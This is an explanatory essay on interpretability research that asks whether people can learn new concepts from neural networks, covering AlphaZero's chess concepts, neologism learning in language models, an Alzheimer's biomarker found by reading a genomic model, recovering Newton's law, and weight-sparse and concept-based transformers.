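AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In their experiment, four grandmasters studied example positions.

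Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them at every step:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected one. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries. Suppose there are only three activations and two steps.

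| | Preferred sequence | Rejected sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |
| Step 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (2, 4, 2) |

The direction v = (1, 0, 0) works because it gives the preferred sequence a higher score at both steps, 5 against 3 and then 6 against 2. Neither of the other two activations would work alone, since each is higher in the preferred sequence at one step and lower at the other. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can find a direction that nobody has a name for. However, it assumes that a concept is a straight direction.

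Schut and colleagues looked for positions with advanced ideas by running two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and keeping the positions where the two versions chose different moves. They searched layers near the end of the network, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

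Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or already known, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another machine, an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying the concept. The researchers trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

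The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. For example, suppose the concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), and that human games vary only along the first axis while AlphaZero's vary only along the second. The closest match from human games is (0.6, 0), which misses by 0.8, and the closest from AlphaZero's is (0, 0.8), which misses by 0.6. The concept counts as novel because the match from human games has the larger error. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

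A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. People may still understand such a concept but rarely get to play it.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

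| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the gain calculated from the fractions is 9. Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

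The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with their results. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of eleven puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement, though much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would provide.

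The study had no control group for the grandmasters, although it did have a comparison for the student network, which was also trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the examples may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They think elite players are less open to such priming because they look for hidden ideas all the time. That is plausible, but a control group would have been better evidence.

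Comparing these players with a second group of grandmasters, who studied equally hard positions chosen without the concept directions, would also show whether looking inside the network helped. The players saw positions and moves, not activations, and chess players had been studying AlphaZero's games for years. The activations were used to choose the examples and group them by concept. If the second group had improved as much, watching AlphaZero play would have been enough.

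A puzzle for one of the concepts illustrates what the players may have learned. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

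Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but combining them is unusual. One grandmaster called the combination useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. If that gain is real, the grandmaster began to use a concept that neither the player nor the researchers could define. In the terms used earlier, the grandmaster would possess the concept without a full reading of it.

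### Where human concepts fade in a chess engine

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's late layers, and Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues give a reason to expect unfamiliar content there in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a different engine, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They fitted probes for six human concepts, including knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre. The best probes were right 80 to 85 per cent of the time in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

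Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether probes fitted on ordinary chess could detect the same concepts in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Memorised openings are useless in Chess960, but the rules and strategic ideas are mostly the same. The engine plays it much worse than ordinary chess. On the 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions they collected, the probes' accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent for knight outposts and from 77 to 73 per cent for control of the centre. Across all concepts and types of probe, accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, which is less than the 10 to 20 per cent given in the paper's abstract.

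Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the engine relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers drift towards "alien representations". The results fit this account, but they could have other explanations. By the late layers, the choice of move may be nearly fixed and information about who controls the centre no longer needed, so the human concept could disappear without an alien one replacing it. Accuracy may be high in the second layer because that layer is close to the raw input, and a probe can easily compute the concept from the board itself. The fall on Chess960 could occur because the engine represents outposts along a slightly different direction in unusual positions, which a probe fitted on ordinary chess would miss. To show that the late layers contain alien concepts, someone would have to find those concepts and demonstrate that the engine uses them.

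### Teaching a model a new word

Chess players can learn from puzzles, but most subjects have no ready supply of them. A model that could describe its concepts in words would be useful in more subjects. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) first give the model a new word for a concept and then ask it what the word means. The model can at least attempt a definition, whereas the philosophers' word "gloobish" gave people no information about the property it named.

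A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add one new token and train only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new token, and pair each one with an answer that has the desired property. Training makes those answers more likely relative to the model's usual answers. They give the model no definition of ~c, so whatever the token comes to mean must come from the examples.

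The researchers next ask the model for synonyms of the word or for a description of ~c answers. Such a reply could easily be a confabulation, so they test it by putting it back into the prompt in place of the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. They score the result by how far it moves the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

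In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, a new word for one-sentence answers. One of the synonyms Gemma gave for it was "lack", which they took for a failure. But when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to the training examples, which averaged 1.2. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word "lack" also cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new word.

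Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" describes what Gemma learned better than the researchers' own label did.

The main experiment used seven concepts. The table shows the share of the gap closed by the new word, by a longer description and by the best single synonym.

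| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

For most concepts, the longer descriptions did nearly as well as the new words. To describe wrong answers, Gemma wrote of "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But Gemma had help from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini noticed how often Gemma used the word rather than relying on what Gemma said about it.

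Other synonyms looked just as odd as "lack". When asked for an "unrivaled" answer, the model gave a more flattering one, and when asked for a "tiny" answer, it was more often wrong. Many of these synonyms may come from the existing words whose embeddings Hewitt and colleagues copied as starting points for the new ones. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "identical". The embeddings for flattery and wrong answers both started from "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched" for flattery, and "small" and "mini" for wrong answers. These seem closer in meaning to the starting words than to flattery or error. A "tiny" answer may also be scored as wrong because it is too short to be right. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, because that experiment started from a word with little meaning of its own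 and the effect carried over to another model.

People learned something new from "lack", but only about how two language models respond to a word. The researchers could check the descriptions because they had chosen all seven concepts and already knew what they meant. The method has therefore shown that a model can sometimes describe what it has learned from examples, but not that it can teach people a new concept.

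Another experiment came closer to an unfamiliar concept. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers that would be more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. People have no simple description of what makes an answer more probable under the model. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The experiment measured control over the model's output, so a natural next step would be to test whether people given Gemma's description of the word could pick the more probable of two answers.

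### An Alzheimer's signal in blood

People could study models trained on scientific data to learn about the world, not just about the models. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a study of Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades was trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Some of this data came from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on top of Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments, and Prima Mente wanted to know how.

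Goodfire's researchers first used probes and found that the model's last layer recorded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of these the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

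The rest was ordinary data analysis. The researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the eleven most consistently useful ones, fitted a logistic regression, which is a simple formula that anyone can inspect, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The usual score for such a test is the probability that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

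| Measurements used | Score on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than the alternatives, but the intervals overlap a great deal because there were so few people. The combined formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. The original classifier was trained on data from only 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

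No laboratory had confirmed the signal when Goodfire published the study, and Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might track the disease or some difference in how researchers collected the samples, and that only experiments can settle this. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* credits Pleiades with demonstrating that the fragments can serve as biomarkers, but data from 25 people cannot establish that. The article also reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

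If the signal holds up, it will be a real case of people learning a fact by reading a network, though the fact involves a familiar concept. Biologists already understood fragment length and were using it to look for cancer, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without looking inside a model. By reading Pleiades, the researchers learned which of many familiar quantities to try first. Goodfire fairly calls this "hypothesis triage", and it is useful when laboratory time is expensive.

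Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, provides a weaker example. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Biologists had already worked out the tree by other means, so the researchers could check their answer. The result shows that the model learned some real biology and that people can find it there, but nobody learned anything new about evolution.

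### Recovering Newton's law

Physics provides a cleaner test, because people can check whether a method recovers a known law. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network computes an interaction between each pair of bodies. To predict a body's acceleration, it adds up the interactions acting on that body and divides the total by a number learned for that body in training.

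Lemos and colleagues then isolated the part of the network that computes the interactions and searched for a short formula that matched its outputs, a technique called symbolic regression. If the network gave interactions of 16, 4 and 1 at distances of 1, 2 and 4, for example, the search should arrive at 16/r². The program tried over a hundred million formulas, rewarding accuracy and penalising length. The winner was Newton's law of gravitation,

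F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after a few months. When the researchers replaced the network's calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 to 1.6 per cent. Some masses remained uncertain because the data contained little information about them. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be estimated only from the body's pull on its neighbours. This is harder for a planet without moons, such as Venus.

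Lemos and colleagues built a good deal of physics into the network. It divided the total interaction on each body by a number for that body, which is Newton's second law, and they forced the interactions within each pair to be equal and opposite, which is his third. They also knew which part of the network to read because they had designed it to represent force. They acknowledge this and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Their result shows that people can extract an unknown formula from a network when they already know what kind of quantity it describes.

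In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, explaining over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained why planets move that way. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had only learned to predict orbits, like Kepler, or had also learned what explains them, like Newton.

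Their test relies on what a model finds easy to learn. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out the force on a planet after seeing very few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the transformer further to output the force, giving it the right answer for 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the law its answers followed. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different laws. One was

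F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance at all. As a check, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression returns whichever formula best fits the transformer's predictions, even when those predictions are poor, so the strange formulas don't necessarily mean that the transformer contains five laws. The more reliable finding is that learning to predict orbits did not prepare the transformer to predict forces.

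Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. But when the researchers trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had kept enough of the position to predict the next move but were less reliable about the rest.

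These experiments test how a model behaves after more training, and don't examine its activations. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the Othello board in such networks, so a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task. The orbit model might likewise contain something close to a force that further training did not reveal. But anyone hoping to learn physics from the model would have no particular reason to expect it to contain Newton's law.

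*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up Vafa and colleagues' problem and reports that adding three assumptions to the training let a transformer learn a sensible model of the orbits. The transformer learned Kepler's ellipses when given a long record of past positions, and Newton's forces when given a short one.

The difference makes sense. With many past positions, a network can fit an ellipse and read off the next point. Geometry alone needs at least three positions to fix an ellipse around a known sun, so a network that sees fewer has to work another way. From two positions it can calculate

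next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet that moves from 10 to 12 along some axis would next reach 14 if nothing pulled on it. If the last term is −0.5, it reaches 13.5 instead. To get that term right, the network needs something equivalent to the force.

Both networks can predict the same orbits, so we may not be able to tell from their outputs which method each one uses. Someone who fully understood the first network would learn about ellipses but not about gravity.

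## Building models so that their contents can be read

The orbit experiments suggest that changes to training can change what a network learns, so developers might be able to train models whose knowledge is easier to read, instead of deciphering whatever training produces. They would have less work to do if some of a model's knowledge became tidy without their help.

### Why a world-model might be tidy

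In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that people should try to read an AI system's world-model rather than its goals and heuristics (rules of thumb for acting). They could then discard the rest of the system and study the world-model for new insights, much as in Microscope AI. They could also train a new system to pursue goals defined by the concepts they found.

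Ruthenis mainly argues that when two complicated systems work together, they need a stable format for the messages between them. A world-model has to supply facts to a planner and to many heuristics, and nobody can predict which facts a plan will need. Every concept should therefore be in a format that all these parts can use, and someone who worked out the format could read the whole store at once. A heuristic needs only a consistent input and output, so its internals can have any structure that works, however tangled. He thinks the argument is stronger for stored concepts than for the simulations a mind runs with them.

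However, a shared format doesn't guarantee that the content will be familiar enough for people to understand. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis for this familiarity.

Ruthenis also concedes that language models didn't look tidy when he wrote. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote differently about the tower but still left it out when writing about Rome. A changed fact about cheese in general also didn't carry over to particular cheeses. He suspects that researchers had not yet found the real world-model, and that a unified one may appear only in more capable systems. Both explanations are possible, but they make his claim hard to test.

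A different problem, according to one commenter, is that a world-model may contain several rough versions of a concept and leave other concepts out, depending on how the system was trained. Suppose a model has one variable that tracks hospital admissions and another that tracks pain. Either could stand for "injury" in the case of a broken leg, but a headache would usually register only as pain. A system built to prevent injuries would behave differently depending on which variable its designers chose. Ruthenis agreed that a model learns only the concepts it has a use for. He thought "human values" might be muddled in this way, but expected other useful targets to be more definite.

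Duplicate concepts are a smaller problem for someone who only wants to learn from the model, since they can study both versions of "injury". Missing concepts are more serious because nobody can read a concept the model never learned.

### A world-model with no agent attached

In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Ruthenis plans to build a readable world-model directly. People would use it to work out how to read neural networks, enhance human intelligence, upload minds or align AI. He wants reading it to be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but doesn't require inventing a new science.

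The plan relies on compression. A program would search for the shortest description of a large body of data, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis expects this description to be well organised, because it would define each regularity once and reuse the definition. If the best concepts for describing the world are alien, the description would have to define them first, and the shortest definitions should be chains of simple steps that start from ordinary Python. A reader could trace any term's definition back to something familiar, then work forward again. The definitions would therefore give readers an order in which to learn the terms, which a network's features don't have.

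Whether this approach works depends on how compressible the world is. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, while a program of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000. If both predict the data equally well, the program gives the shorter description. But if the network's better predictions save 20 million bits in recording the data, the shortest description includes the network's million unexplained numbers and isn't readable. Ruthenis acknowledges that his argument assumes the world is structured so that simple definitions give the shortest description.

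He divides the work into three subproblems:

- **Abstraction-learning** means finding the high-level variable that a set of low-level ones share, such as the cell that a collection of molecules forms. This is the problem that work on natural latents addresses, and Ruthenis considers it highly tractable.
- **Truesight** means recognising a known concept when it appears in different data. The top story on a news site may concern an election one day and a flood the next, so a fixed rule linking that part of the page to one subject would fail. Ruthenis had a conceptual picture of this problem but no formal statement.
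- **Dataset-assembly** means dividing raw data into comparable examples from which to learn a concept. The difficulty is circular, since people need examples to learn a concept and need the concept to recognise examples. He had only preliminary ideas about how to start.

Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years. A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replied that new tools can make an old problem much easier, as cars did for fast travel. The commenter pointed out that the field already used neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and asked what was new. Ruthenis answered privately, so the objection has no public answer. His argument that translation between programming languages adds only a fixed overhead doesn't answer it either,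 because it doesn't address how long the search for a good program takes.

Another commenter argued that a good world-model needs an agent to build it, because even the wrinkles in shirts could be studied endlessly and only something with goals can decide what deserves attention. Ruthenis suggested that people could make that decision by choosing the data, and could themselves combine the model's concepts into inventions. This is plausible for a well-defined subject such as cell biology, but less so when people don't know which data matter.

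A third objection is based on Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is complex too, yet people can use it one article at a time. He is right that the theorem doesn't rule out a readable structure, though it gives no reason to expect one. He also accepts that a compression method this powerful could help someone build a dangerous agent, and would share the details only with people he trusted.

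### Probing models of two Atari games

Small learned world models offer a partial test of how tidy such models are. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that predict the next frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang fitted linear probes to recover facts about each game from the networks' activations. The table gives the best results for Breakout. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

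| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score aren't very informative about the networks, because the same probe works on raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, because both networks make its position much easier to recover than raw pixels do, although its height remains fairly uncertain. In Pong, which has fewer objects, the networks tracked the ball much better.

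The results on format are mixed. In IRIS, the probe for the ball's horizontal position worked about equally well in every layer of the transformer, as Ruthenis's argument would predict. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for Breakout scored −0.27 while a small neural network scored 0.91. That layer still contained the information, but in a different format from the middle of the network.

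Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But a larger push in almost any direction might do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A better test would be to push along the direction for "ball further right" and check whether the ball moves right in the predicted frame.

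Neither network can show whether a world-model becomes separate from the rest of a mind, because their designers trained them as simulators from the start. The probes also tested only for quantities that the game stores. Zhang's study supports the idea that learned world-models contain some familiar variables in a simple form, but it doesn't show what else they contain.

### Networks with most weights at zero

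Developers can build readable structure into a model instead of waiting for it to emerge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers explain that such a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

The method adds one operation to ordinary training. After each adjustment, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of four, for example,

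(0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7).

The program still calculates adjustments for weights set to zero, so a connection can return if it becomes useful. Training starts with all the weights and usually reduces the number of nonzero ones over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also keep only about one in four activations.

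Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

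The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, one bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so only two brackets exceed the threshold. But if a nested list grows to 40 tokens, two brackets average only 0.05, and the circuit should wrongly close the list with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full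 model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Their account predicted errors on inputs they hadn't used to construct it, which is strong evidence that they had read the mechanism correctly.

These concepts were familiar, however, and the researchers chose the tasks. To find an unfamiliar concept, someone would have to start from the connections without knowing what they were for. Gao and colleagues thought this might be possible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. They thought the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task, since its components have 283 such connections and the parts left out of its simplified description have another 1,217.

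### What sparsity costs

For models of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but it adds many more zeros to process.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because of hardware. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so sparse models use the processor's more flexible circuits, which can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think better methods could narrow the gap but never close it, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match leading systems. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens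 of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both the extra computing power and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

One way to limit the computing power needed is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues left a trained ordinary model unchanged and trained a sparse model and a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change through the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second example, involving the end of a line of code, worked less well. They suggest building a sparse model of this kind for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. That would need less computing power, but people would have to choose the subject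 in advance.

Limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block to be active for any token. A language model given descriptions of the neurons was right 87 per cent of the time about whether they would be active, compared with 61 per cent for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 50 per cent. From 35 models, the researchers estimated that a model with 8 active neurons per layer needs to be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to predict equally well. The results are encouraging, but the models had only five layers and children's stories use simple concepts.

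### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit can perform a task without being what the full network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple English and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

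Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The examples used for the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori then tried sentences with two men or two women, where this shortcut always fails. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so the search had found a shortcut that the model itself didn't rely on.

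Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and suspects that it would have found more faithful circuits if it had replaced deleted activations with their averages, as OpenAI did. One commenter suggested testing each circuit against many different sets of deletions, including the most damaging ones, as newer forms of parameter decomposition do. Until someone repeats the comparison with a better search, the figure of 16 is good evidence that sparse models can do a task with fewer parts, but weaker evidence about which parts they normally use. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes.

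Studying weights one at a time avoids this search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places as a short Python test. They then restored the weight only where the test was true and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

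Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the test is true lowers the loss to 2.002. This reverses 0.008 of the 0.010 increase, so the recovery is 0.8. If restoring the weight everywhere else also recovers much of the increase, the test has missed much of what the weight does. A description passed if the recovery was at least 0.75 where the test was true and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and if the test was true at no more than half of the positions.

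On new text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's reliably passed the tests, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. One weight in a sparse model, for instance, mattered at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Such a description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. The tests also use only nearby tokens, so a weight that served a more abstract concept, familiar or not, would probably count as unreadable. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no description.

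### World-models written as programs

Two systems from 2025 build world-models that are readable in roughly Ruthenis's sense, though for much simpler worlds. In PoE-World, by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, a language model watches a little of a game and writes many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of what happens next. The system then fits a weight to each program and multiplies their predictions:

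P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^θ₁ × P₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights. Suppose a ball is beside a wall on its right. One program, with weight 1, predicts that the ball will keep moving right. Another, with weight 2, predicts that it will bounce.

| Outcome | "Keeps moving" | "Bounces" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Stays | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

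For "left", the product is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, and dividing by the sum of the products for all three outcomes gives a probability of 0.88. A program that gives every outcome the same probability doesn't change the result, so each program can cover one kind of event and assign equal probabilities in all other cases.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard for learning systems because rewards are rare. A planner that used the learned programs played efficiently after only a few observations and also worked on new levels.

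OneLife, by Zaid Khan and colleagues, gives each program a condition, so a rule about zombies, for example, applies only when a zombie is nearby. This lets the system fit the weight of a rare rule without involving all the others. OneLife learned from a single unguided attempt at a version of Crafter, a survival game in which much depends on chance, and beat a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

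Anyone who can program can read such a rule, change it and see what happens, although a prediction that depends on many weighted rules may still be hard to follow. The larger limitation is that both systems receive the world already divided into objects such as balls, walls and zombies, so they skip much of what Ruthenis calls truesight and dataset-assembly. A language model writes the rules, and it is likely to propose concepts that people have already used in code. A combination of rules could still define something new, but neither game tested that.

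### What happens to a concept nobody has

Developers can also decide in advance which concepts a model will represent. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling has a layer just before its output that represents the concepts. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, an unlabelled part and a remainder.

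This approach is far more efficient than using sparse weights. The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the model's weights, and the model's average benchmark results were within about 10 per cent of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Among smaller models, the loss in performance didn't grow with model size, and the larger of these models relied more on concepts and less on the remainder.

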